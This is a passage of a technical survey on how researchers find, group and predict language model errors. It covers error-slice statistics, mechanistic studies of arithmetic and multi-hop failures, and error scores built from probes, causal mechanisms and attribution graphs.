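Researchers can group errors in text by what the question required or by what went wrong in the answer. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) groups them by what the question required. GPT-4o mini reads each benchmark question with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill involved. Repeated clustering arranges these phrases into a tree, and GPT-4o mini summarizes each branch. At every branch, a statistical test checks whether the evaluated model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. EvalTree reports a branch as a weakness only if accuracy is also low in all its larger sub-branches. Otherwise it searches further down the tree, so a model that is poor at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic isn't reported as weak in "algebra".

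Grouping a set of competition mathematics problems showed that GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right when counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% right when using trigonometry in geometry. The answer key needs auditing first, however, because a low score can come from faulty scoring. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on one group of requests because of a problem with the scoring. Many of those requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

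*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai et al., 2026) groups errors by what went wrong in the answer. An analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and writes a short label for the first major error. A second stage merges the labels into categories and assigns each error to one of them. The method produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common were leaving out something required (15.6%) and misunderstanding the task (11.5%). On three benchmarks meant to test knowledge and reasoning, about 44% of errors were mistakes such as miscalculation or miscounting rather than mainly reasoning errors.

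The published agreement figures come from another language model rather than human raters. That model accepted 91% of the individual analyses and preferred the assigned category to a random alternative 92% of the time, though the second test is easy because a random category usually fits badly. The closest comparison with human judgment is on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, where the method divided GPT-4o's errors among categories in roughly the same proportions as people had. Those proportions can match even if the method and people disagree about many individual errors. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and inspected 100 examples by hand, the new label described a different error in 25% of them.

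They also analyzed only about 10% of each model's failures. If a type of error occurs five times among all the failures, a 10% sample will miss all five 59% of the time. That is acceptable for a survey of common errors, but someone investigating rare ones should analyze every failure.

Agents' errors are harder to sort because a transcript can contain many actions, and one early mistake can cause many later ones. The ErrorAtlas data include tests of tool use, with a category for tool errors such as acting without first retrieving the necessary data or working in the wrong directory. Clio, an internal Anthropic system that Zeng and colleagues mention, arranges whole conversations into trees by characteristics such as topic. Grouping agent transcripts this way could show which tasks fail most often, but an investigator would still have to find the step where each run went wrong.

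### How many slices look bad by luck

At a 1% error rate, a slice of 200 inputs should contain 2 errors. If the slice's true error rate is no higher than average, the chance of k or more errors is

P(k or more) = sum over i from k to 200 of C(200, i) × 0.01^i × 0.99^(200 − i),

where C(200, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs from 200. The table gives the number of slices that would reach each count by luck. Its last column uses 3,666 slices, the number of tag combinations that HiBug2 produced in the comparison with GH-ESD.

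| Errors in a slice of 200 | Chance for one slice | Expected among 100 slices | Expected among 3,666 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 5.2% | 5.2 | 190 |
| 6 or more | 1.6% | 1.6 | 59 |
| 7 or more | 0.43% | 0.4 | 16 |
| 8 or more | 0.10% | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| 9 or more | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.8 |

A search over 100 slices should find one or two with at least three times the average error rate, even if the errors are scattered at random. Someone can usually think of a reason why those slices are difficult.

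The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 slices the threshold is 0.05%, and a slice needs at least 9 errors to meet it. This makes it very unlikely that any slice is flagged by chance, but it misses most slices that really do have a higher error rate. A slice with a true error rate of 3% would reach 9 errors only 15% of the time.

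The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It ranks the m slices from the smallest p-value to the largest and accepts every slice up to the highest rank i at which

p-value at rank i ≤ 0.05 × i / m.

Instead of trying to exclude every false slice, it aims to limit them to an average of 5% of the accepted ones. If five of the 100 slices have p-values of 0.002, it accepts all five, while Bonferroni accepts none. (The usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways, which overlapping slices may not be.)

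One version of GH-ESD remained stable under this correction. The default version searches many small windows, some with as few as five objects, for the steepest rise, so it can easily find a steep one by chance.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that EvalTree does not correct for the number of branches it tests, and suggest allowing for this when choosing the accuracy threshold. The problem would be severe for rare errors. By default, EvalTree can report a branch with only five questions. If the threshold is 99% accuracy, a single error in those five is enough for EvalTree to report the branch, because a model with a 1% error rate gets at least one of five questions wrong only 4.9% of the time.

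Testing on new data is the most convincing check. The researcher picks a few promising slices, settles their descriptions, and then collects new inputs that fit. Only the tests on these new inputs need correcting for multiple comparisons. With three candidates the Bonferroni threshold is 1.67%, so 6 errors in 200 new inputs would just pass. A slice with a true error rate of 3% would pass 56% of the time with 200 new inputs and nearly 90% with 500. The new data also gives a fairer estimate of the error rate, since some of the errors in a slice that stood out among 100 were probably due to chance. New inputs are easy to generate for tasks such as IOI, so the suspicion about romantic objects would be easy to test this way.

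### Whether people can use the slices

A slice can pass these tests and still be of little use if nobody can tell what its members have in common, or if people agree on a wrong description. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested for both problems. They ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on an object detection model and showed 15 people 40 of the resulting slices. For each slice, the participants had to describe a group of images on which the model did badly. As a baseline, they did the same for random samples of misclassified images.

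They then checked 180 of these descriptions on new images. For each, they found up to 40 images that matched and calculated

gap = accuracy on all images of the object − accuracy on the images that match the description.

A description counted as correct if the gap was larger than a set threshold, such as 20 percentage points. People were more likely to write a correct description when they saw slices from Domino or PlaneSpot than when they saw random errors.

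But descriptions that fit more of the images in a slice were not significantly more likely to be correct. If all 20 images in a slice show stop signs in snow, "snow" is an obvious description, but the model may detect most other stop signs in snow well. People also often described the same slice differently. Johnson and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations never checked descriptions on new data, and some treated a slice's coherence as evidence of its usefulness.

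Later studies report mixed results, and most address easier questions. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that manual inspection of the top slice from each of three methods failed to establish what made that slice distinctive. The slices had high error rates but overlapped little with the reference slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) notes that there was no proper measure of coherence that worked without predefined slices, and proposes one based on the geometry of the data. The user study in *HiBug2* had only four participants. All four preferred HiBug2 to its predecessor on every criterion, but their preferences don't show whether the slices were correct.

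People may get more from these tools when they already have a suspicion to test. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that selects the slice of inputs that meet a criterion stated in words. Models did significantly worse on 7 of 26 known slices, and SemSlicer identified all 7. Practitioners also found it useful on their own problems. The user has to think of the right criterion, but this also keeps the number of tests small.

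### Errors with nothing in common

Some errors will not belong to any slice. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment on ImageNet, most of the affected test images depended on just one training image. If a model's errors come from hundreds of separate gaps in its training data, they may share no property that correct answers lack. Clustering will still put them into groups, and a language model will still name the groups. ErrorMap instructs the model to choose the single most relevant category for each error, so the fact that nearly every error has a category is not evidence that errors in the same category share a cause.

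It is therefore useful to report how many errors the confirmed slices account for:

excess errors = errors in the slice − inputs in the slice × error rate outside it.

For the 200 inputs with dates, this is 20 − 200 × 0.0082, or about 18. The other 82 of the model's 100 errors remain unexplained. Some may belong to slices too small to detect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may miss kinds of failure that are underrepresented in the data.

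Errors in the same category can also have different causes, as two of the examples that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give of a missing required element illustrate. One model had to find every solution in positive whole numbers to a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001. It found all three orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but put only one in its final answer. In the other example, someone asked GPT-4o what the drug Tasmar contains. It named the active ingredient and explained what the drug does, but left out the inactive ingredients. The first model found the complete answer but failed to report it, while GPT-4o seems to have answered a different question, so there is no reason to expect the same internal parts to be responsible for both errors.

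One mechanism can cause errors on many topics. The mechanism that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to credit Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write could also produce a false birthplace for one person and a false employer for another. Grouping by topic would separate these errors even though they have the same cause.

Interventions can help sort errors by mechanism. On IOI, changing the object's influence on the added attention heads corrected many errors, but only some of those corrections depended on the S-Inhibition heads. So the same change can correct errors on the same task that involve different routes through the network. An investigator who finds an intervention that fixes one error in a slice can apply it to the others, and those it doesn't fix probably need a separate explanation.

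## Predicting failures from a known mechanism

One test of an explanation is whether it predicts errors that nobody has seen yet. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a model's internal workings should help developers predict, before releasing the model, which inputs will cause trouble. The prediction has to come before the failures, and it should cover ordinary inputs, because breaking a model with a specially built input reveals little about its everyday errors. It should also be more accurate than a guess made without looking inside the model, such as that longer sums go wrong more often.

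The best evidence comes from arithmetic, where a program can generate any number of problems and check every answer.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studies how Llama 3 8B completes prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model treats each number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce 158 in a single step. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, are enough for most of this computation.

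Most of these neurons follow a simple numerical rule. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even, leaves a certain remainder or has a certain digit in a certain place. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron adds a little to the logits of some answers:

support for an answer = sum over neurons of (activity of the neuron × its output weight for that answer).

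Suppose three neurons are active on 226 − 68, and each adds 1 to the score of every number that fits its rule. The neuron for the range is real, but the other two and all the scores are invented.

| Rule for the result | 158 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has 5 in the tens place | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total support | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The right answer wins by 1. If the neuron for the tens digit fails to respond to this sum, 158 and 168 tie at 2. A small influence from elsewhere in the network can then produce the wrong answer, even if every rule is true.

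There is good evidence that such rules produce correct answers. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums.

The evidence about errors is much more limited. Llama 3 8B gets about 3% of these additions and 4% of the subtractions wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons applied to the failed prompts, contrary to their first suspicion that too few did. The neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly higher on the prompts the model got right. From this they conclude that errors come mainly from weak support for the right answer.

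That comparison was made after the failures occurred, and a slight difference between two averages can't show which sums will go wrong. The conclusion is also partly true by definition, since an answer with less support has a lower logit and is less likely to be the model's output. Turning it into a forecast would be difficult, because calculating the exact support for 158 requires running the model, which already produces the answer. The alternative is to predict each neuron's activity from its rule. But if errors occur when a neuron fails to respond to a sum that fits its rule, those predictions will be wrong for the same sums the model gets wrong.

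Researchers can inspect how a model represents each number before it does any arithmetic. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that the embeddings of number tokens follow a wave-like pattern, and that departures from this pattern explain some arithmetic errors. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) reports that strengthening the pattern can reduce errors. To turn these findings into a forecast, researchers could list the numbers with the least regular embeddings, then test whether sums containing them fail more often.

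### Forecasting errors in carrying

A model that writes a sum one digit at a time must choose the first digit before the others. In 147 + 255 = 402, the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the units column and passes through the tens. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) trained probes on two models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, at the point where they write the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the answer's tens digit much better than its units digit, for which accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. Baeumel and colleagues inferred that the models look only one column ahead.

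This rule predicts which sums will be hard. In 147 + 293 the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry into the hundreds. In 147 + 255 they add up to 9, and the carry depends on the units, which the model supposedly ignores. Baeumel and colleagues assume that it then guesses and is right half the time. Two digits can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only 9 leaves the carry uncertain, so they predicted an accuracy on the first digit of

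(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%.

Gemma scored 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. These scores match the rule's prediction less closely than they seem to, because the 19 values are not equally common. Ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts 95% for random digits. Three of the four scores are higher than that, which suggests that the models have some information about the units.

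The tests on particular kinds of sum are more convincing. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. Both models did badly on the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits add up to 9, and well in the other three. They then used the rule to predict that Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, would often get the thousands digit wrong in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. In this sum, a carry starts in the tens column and has to pass through the hundreds to reach the thousands. Llama 3's accuracy on that digit did drop sharply.

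Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a forecast. The researchers looked inside two models, formulated a rule, and confirmed it on ordinary sums and on a third model. The rule also narrows the search for errors. If all the errors Gemma makes without a worked example fall among the 10% of sums that the rule marks as uncertain, Gemma gets about 29% of those sums wrong, compared with 2.9% of all sums. But the rule doesn't explain why the model fails on one uncertain sum and succeeds on the next, since it treats each outcome as random.

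It is also unclear how much the probes added, because applying the rule requires only the digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found a similar weakness in far stronger models without looking inside them. It counts a "close carry" error when a column sums to 9 and the model carries, or sums to 10 and the model doesn't. These errors and errors from misaligning the two numbers together made up 87.9% of addition errors in Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% in GPT-5 and 92.4% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each close carry fails independently with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the close-carry errors largely fitted this formula. With a p of 2% and ten close carries, the chance of a correct answer is about 82%. A forecast from internal evidence has to be better than a simple formula like this one to show that looking inside was worthwhile.

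In the introduction to an earlier paper, *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) say that their analysis predicted a rare failure and experiments confirmed it. They trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers, and it handled 45 + 55 = 100 well but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry passes through more columns. However, their account of the training says they found this failure in graphs of the model's loss, after sorting the sums by the steps each requires. They derived those steps from the rules of addition, so someone could have sorted the sums the same way without studying the network. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke and Neo (2024) likewise found long carries by looking for the cases on which small models failed.

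### Why some carries fail and others don't

A theory of noisy carrying offers a reason why two sums with the same uncertain column could turn out differently. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, define the "carry potential" of a digit as

Φ = (sum of the next column to the right) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, Φ is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. Wen and colleagues propose that a model estimates Φ with a small random error and then rounds down. An error of −0.03 would turn 1.02 into 0.99, and the model would write 3 instead of 4. If the error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

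chance of a wrong carry = Q(δ / σ) + Q((1 − δ) / σ),

where δ is the fractional part of Φ and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

They tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Errors were common when Φ was just above or below a whole number and rare in between, and the best-fitting σ was about 0.05. At that noise level, the chance of a wrong carry is 34% for 147 + 255 but only 5% for 149 + 259, where Φ is 1.08. The rule of looking one column ahead gives 50% for both. The two theories make different predictions for ordinary sums, so an experiment could decide between them, though σ may well differ for shorter sums and other models.

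The formula accounted for 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors. But Wen and colleagues chose σ to fit those same errors, so the formula describes them well but did not predict them. They also found evidence for the theory inside the model. In one group of sums, they pushed the model's final internal state toward a higher or lower carry. It took a smaller push to change the digit in sums the model had got wrong than in sums it had got right, as one would expect if the errors lie close to a boundary.

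Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, then tested whether the formula extends to multiplication, a task the theory was not built on. Even after they refitted the noise level, the formula described Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit multiplication worse than a constant error rate would have. They suggest this is because adding several partial products mixes the carries together. Carries can also reach 17 in these problems, whereas they never exceed 2 when adding three numbers.

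Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one in 92.7% of 3,542 cases. Random wrong digits would match in 4 cases out of 9. So if the model gets the tens digit of 23 × 12 = 276 wrong, 256 and 296 are more likely than 266 and 286. This would help predict the wrong answer, but not which problems the model will fail. The pattern is model-specific, with a rate of about 69% in two other Qwen models and no better than chance in Llama and Gemma models of similar size. Bolton and colleagues think the network may track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, but they have not yet examined the network's internals to check.

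### Why models accept wrong sums

Models could correct their arithmetic mistakes if they noticed them, but they often don't notice. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *The Validation Gap*. They gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether each solution was valid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16. Others had the right sum but a wrong conclusion, such as "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples." Average accuracy ranged from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its math-trained version.

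The circuits Bertolazzi and colleagues found depend heavily on "consistency heads", attention heads that compare the numbers in the solution with each other. These heads are in the lower and middle layers, while the model computes the actual sum mainly in higher layers, so the check happens before the model has fully worked out the answer. The researchers call this separation the validation gap. When they added activity from higher layers to the internal state in lower layers, the models became significantly better at detecting errors.

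This account implies that a solution with the same wrong number in its calculation and conclusion, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", should be especially hard to reject, because the two numbers agree. This prediction is useful for real mistakes because a model that miscalculates a sum will usually repeat the result in its conclusion. But the researchers inserted the errors in the study, using wrong numbers from 10 to 19, and a model's own errors are probably more plausible to it. They also searched for circuits only on pairs of solutions that the model had judged correctly, so the circuits explain how it detects errors better than why it misses them.

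### Two-step questions

A model can state two facts correctly and still fail a question that combines them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected 82,020 such questions. They selected cases in which a model answered both steps correctly on their own but failed the combined question. They also removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the wording.

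To find out when a model identifies Lennon, they took its internal state at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. In six models from the Llama and Pythia families, the entity linking the two facts in a question, as Lennon does here, usually appeared in the early layers, and the final answer appeared in later layers at the end of the prompt. This suggested that a model can fail when it identifies Lennon too late, because the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife.

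The timing supports this only weakly. On average, the first step finished later in failures than in successes in four of the six models, and earlier in the other two. The largest delay was in Llama 3 8B, from layer 8.9 to layer 11.9 out of 32. These averages also exclude the many questions where the method never detected the intermediate name.

Biran and colleagues therefore tried an intervention called back-patching. They copied the internal state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue from there, which gave it a second pass through the layers in between. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

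However, they counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by luck, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. The attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be very different. Running the same search with states from unrelated questions would show how much luck contributes. The result does show that the model often has the information it needs, but it doesn't establish that lateness was the problem.

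Later studies give the theory partial support. *CaKE* (2025) tested back-patching on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and found that it helped when a model failed one question about an intermediate entity but could answer others. When the model failed every question that went through that entity, copying information from the end of the first step to the end of the prompt usually worked better. *Back Attention* (2025) describes its results as partly consistent with late resolution, but it also found that information about the intermediate entity can lead the model to give that entity, "John Lennon", as its answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that back-patching works by compensating for weak recall in the early layers, which would explain the same corrections without late resolution.

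All of these studies started from questions that the models had already failed. To test whether late resolution predicts failure, researchers could measure when the first step finishes on new questions, predict failure where it finishes late, and only then check the answers. They should compare these predictions with a guess made without looking inside the model, such as that it fails more often on questions about obscure people.

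### Failures built from a description

The earliest predictions of this kind were about inputs that researchers designed to cause failures. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by avoiding repeated ones, repeating the right name should cause errors. They added a sentence that repeats it, as in "Mary and John went to the store. Mary had a good day. John gave a drink to". The share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Mentioning the wrong name once more did not have this effect, so the result is good evidence for the mechanism.

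Researchers have also predicted errors in image classifiers from what individual neurons respond to. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas described neurons by the combinations of concepts they respond to, then pasted matching objects into pictures to change the classifier's answer. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues found neurons in OpenAI's CLIP model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This suggested that writing in an image could change how CLIP classified it, and CLIP did identify an apple as an iPod when a paper label on it read "iPod".

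These experiments show that a description captures something real about a model, but they are weaker evidence about its errors on ordinary inputs. Someone constructing inputs to make the model fail can keep trying until one works, so researchers need to publish the unsuccessful attempts too. A forecast about ordinary inputs can be wrong in more ways, because it can predict errors that don't occur and miss errors that do.

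A built failure may also have nothing to do with the errors that people actually want to explain. The ordinary IOI prompts never mention the right name twice, so the effect that Wang and colleagues predicted cannot account for any of the 884 errors that Zhang and colleagues studied. The published circuit gave no warning about bones or snacks, and Zhang and colleagues traced the influence of such words only by starting from the errors. (The worst cases for the circuit that chooses a later year were predictable, but there it was the circuit that failed and not the model.)

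| Proposed cause of failure | Did the prediction come first? | Inputs | Did it beat an outside guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak support from many small rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | No | Ordinary sums | Not tested |
| Looking only one column ahead (Baeumel and colleagues) | Yes | Ordinary sums, some chosen by type of carry | Unclear, since the rule needs only the digits |
| Noisy carrying in addition (Wen and colleagues) | No, fitted to the same errors | Ordinary sums | Not tested |
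| Noisy carrying in multiplication (Bolton and colleagues) | Yes, apart from the noise level | Ordinary products | No, worse than a constant error rate |
| Checking a sum before computing it (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | No | Inserted errors | Not tested |
| Finding the first fact too late (Biran and colleagues) | No | Questions already failed | Not tested |
| Repeating the right name (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Built to fail | Not tested |
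| Adding objects or words to images (Mu and Andreas; Goh and colleagues) | Yes | Built to fail | Not tested |

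## Scoring individual answers for likely error

A model's output or internal activity on a question may indicate that its answer is unreliable, even when nobody can predict which questions the model will get wrong. An error score turns this evidence into a number that is higher for answers more likely to be wrong, so that people can check those answers first. Scoring an answer is easier than predicting errors in advance because the model has already run on the prompt.

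Researchers usually judge error scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing scores. For the same reason, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a score helps find an error that occurs once in 500 answers.

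### Three sources of a score

The model's output is the cheapest source. If an answer has n tokens, to which the model gave probabilities c₁ to cₙ, a common measure is

confidence = (log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log cₙ) / n.

Low confidence suggests an error. One can also ask the model whether its answer is right and use the probability it gives to "yes".

A probe uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is wrong. Researchers train it on answers already marked right or wrong, and it may detect information that never reaches the output. But it needs many examples of errors. It may also learn a feature that only correlates with errors in the training set, such as a topic, and fail on answers where that correlation doesn't hold.

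When researchers know the mechanism behind a model's correct answers, they can check whether it was active on a new prompt. They can build this check almost entirely from correct answers, which are plentiful when errors are rare.

### Checking for the usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues compared all three sources in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The five tasks were completing IOI prompts, answering the price-range question earlier researchers gave Alpaca, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and pretending not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from. For each task, they started from a mechanism proposed in earlier work. On IOI, the key variable is whether the name to output came first or second in the prompt.

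Suppose the model answers "Mary" to a new prompt that mentions Mary first and John second. To check this answer by counterfactual simulation, the researchers first use prompts that the model got right to find the directions in its internal state that hold the position variable. They record this part of the state on the new prompt and copy it into the model's run on an older prompt, about Anna and Tom, that it answered correctly. Everything else in that run stays the same. Mary came first, so if the position variable produced the answer, the model should now output Anna. They repeat the swap with k older prompts:

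score = number of swaps that give the predicted name / k.

If 19 of 20 swaps give the predicted name, the score is 0.95 and the answer probably came from the usual mechanism. If only 11 do, something else probably produced "Mary", and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable's value from the same directions. Its probability for the most likely value is the score. A 98% probability of "first" suggests a reliable answer. A probability of 55% means the state is close to the boundary between "first" and "second", where the model is more likely to make a mistake.

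Both methods test whether the variable has a clear value, but not whether that value is right. If a word like "bone" pushed the position variable firmly toward the wrong name, the swaps would consistently reproduce the mistake and the answer would pass.

The table gives the AUROC of each method on ordinary prompts, using the better version where there were several.

| Task | Confidence | Probe on the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
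|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Price range | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.888 |
| Country of a city | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.924 | 0.603 |
| MMLU | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Harry Potter | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.774 |

Counterfactual simulation was nearly perfect on IOI but did no better than confidence on MMLU. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because MMLU questions range from law to algebra and share only their multiple-choice format, so the known mechanism covers little of what the model does.

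The advantage was clearer when prompts were changed in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, such as using a different currency symbol or rewording the instructions. Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of 10 such settings and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier baselines. On IOI with Chinese names, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for confidence and 0.607 for the probe. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help detect errors. However, the changes were chosen to make the model less accurate. With Chinese names, the model's accuracy on IOI fell from 98% to 83%, and the additional errors may have little in common with its rare errors on ordinary prompts.

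The method also depends on errors slightly more than it seems to. Counterfactual simulation and value probing don't train on wrong answers, but the researchers report using layers around the one with the highest AUROC, and calculating an AUROC requires some errors. More importantly, half of the answers in every test set were errors by design, while the model's actual error rate on ordinary IOI prompts was about 2%.

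Huang and colleagues also found that a variable could be causally important and still predict errors poorly. In general, the better the swaps worked on known prompts, the higher the AUROC. But for some variables in early layers, the swaps worked very well and the AUROC was low. They think the model computes these variables easily whether or not it answers correctly. Checking an early variable won't reveal an error that arises later in the network.

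### Classifying attribution graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, score each step of a model's written reasoning without first identifying a mechanism for the task. Their method, circuit-based reasoning verification, replaces every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder. When the model finishes a step, they build an attribution graph for the step's last token and summarize it as a list of numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly they activate, and how densely they are connected. A classifier trained on steps marked right or wrong then turns these numbers into an error score.

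They tested this on arithmetic expressions, Boolean expressions such as "(True or False) and True", and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They discarded every step after a solution's first error, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step should count as right. AUROC was 0.9247 on arithmetic, compared with 0.7645 for the best of ten other methods. It was 0.7587 compared with 0.5881 on Boolean logic, and 0.7017 compared with 0.6255 on GSM8K.

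Some of this lead may reflect weak baselines. The ten methods included two ordinary probes, and neither exceeded an AUROC of 0.57 on any task, but *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports 0.955 for a simple probe on mathematics problems, though with only 100 examples and a different model. The signal also seems to depend less on the shape of the graph than on the nodes' activity and influence. When Zhao and colleagues removed the measures of how the nodes are connected, AUROC on arithmetic fell only from 0.925 to 0.909. Removing the measures of activity and influence lowered it to 0.883.

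More surprisingly, graphs built at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step being scored, gave an AUROC of 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.703 on GSM8K. Much of the evidence of an error is therefore present before the model makes it.

Classifiers did poorly on tasks they had not been trained on. A classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUROC of 0.570 on GSM8K, below the best simple method, and one trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on Boolean logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together gave 0.905 on arithmetic and 0.706 on GSM8K. A classifier can therefore learn several kinds of error at once, but it may not recognize kinds that were missing from its training data, which could easily include rare ones.

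Zhao and colleagues also used the scores to find errors they could try to correct. For 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7, and got 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication step, and the graph for that step contained an unusually active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147.

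In another case, the model had to evaluate −(5 + (4 × 9)). It correctly computed 41 inside the parentheses, then subtracted 41 from −1 to get −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead, which gives the correct answer, −41.

These corrections confirm that the features influenced what the model wrote, but they provide much less evidence about why it went wrong. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the next token, so setting it to zero in the first example is nearly the same as preventing the model from writing "Multiply". The cause of the error is whatever made that feature so active too early. Zhao and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and two case studies can't show how often such a correction would work or how many correct steps it would make wrong.

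Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, also used attribution graphs to study models that answer from retrieved documents. They compared graphs of 500 right and 500 wrong answers on each of three sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Graphs of right answers had longer paths and more connections, while graphs of wrong answers were more fragmented and relied on a few dominant nodes. A classifier trained on the graphs was on average 11.53% more accurate than asking the model whether its answer was right.

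That comparison favors the graphs. It treated the model as judging an answer "right" whenever "yes" was more probable than "no". If a model nearly always approves its own answers, this rule does badly on a test set that is half errors, even if the probability of "yes" is consistently lower for wrong answers. A better comparison would rank the answers by that probability.

Guo and colleagues also found that wrong answers depended less on early processing of the question and more on passages that superficially matched it. They therefore increased attention among the question's words in early layers, reduced early attention to the passages, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions that came with both useful and irrelevant passages, a net gain of about 34 correct answers. They seem to have used the same 667 questions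 to design the change, so it needs testing on new ones.

### Whether internal activity adds to the output

Poorly designed tests can make error scores based on a model's internal activity look much better than they are. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) evaluated 22 hallucination detection methods on six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, comparing the wording of the two answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. A probe could do equally well on that dataset by picking up differences in wording, which would not help with answers the model writes itself.

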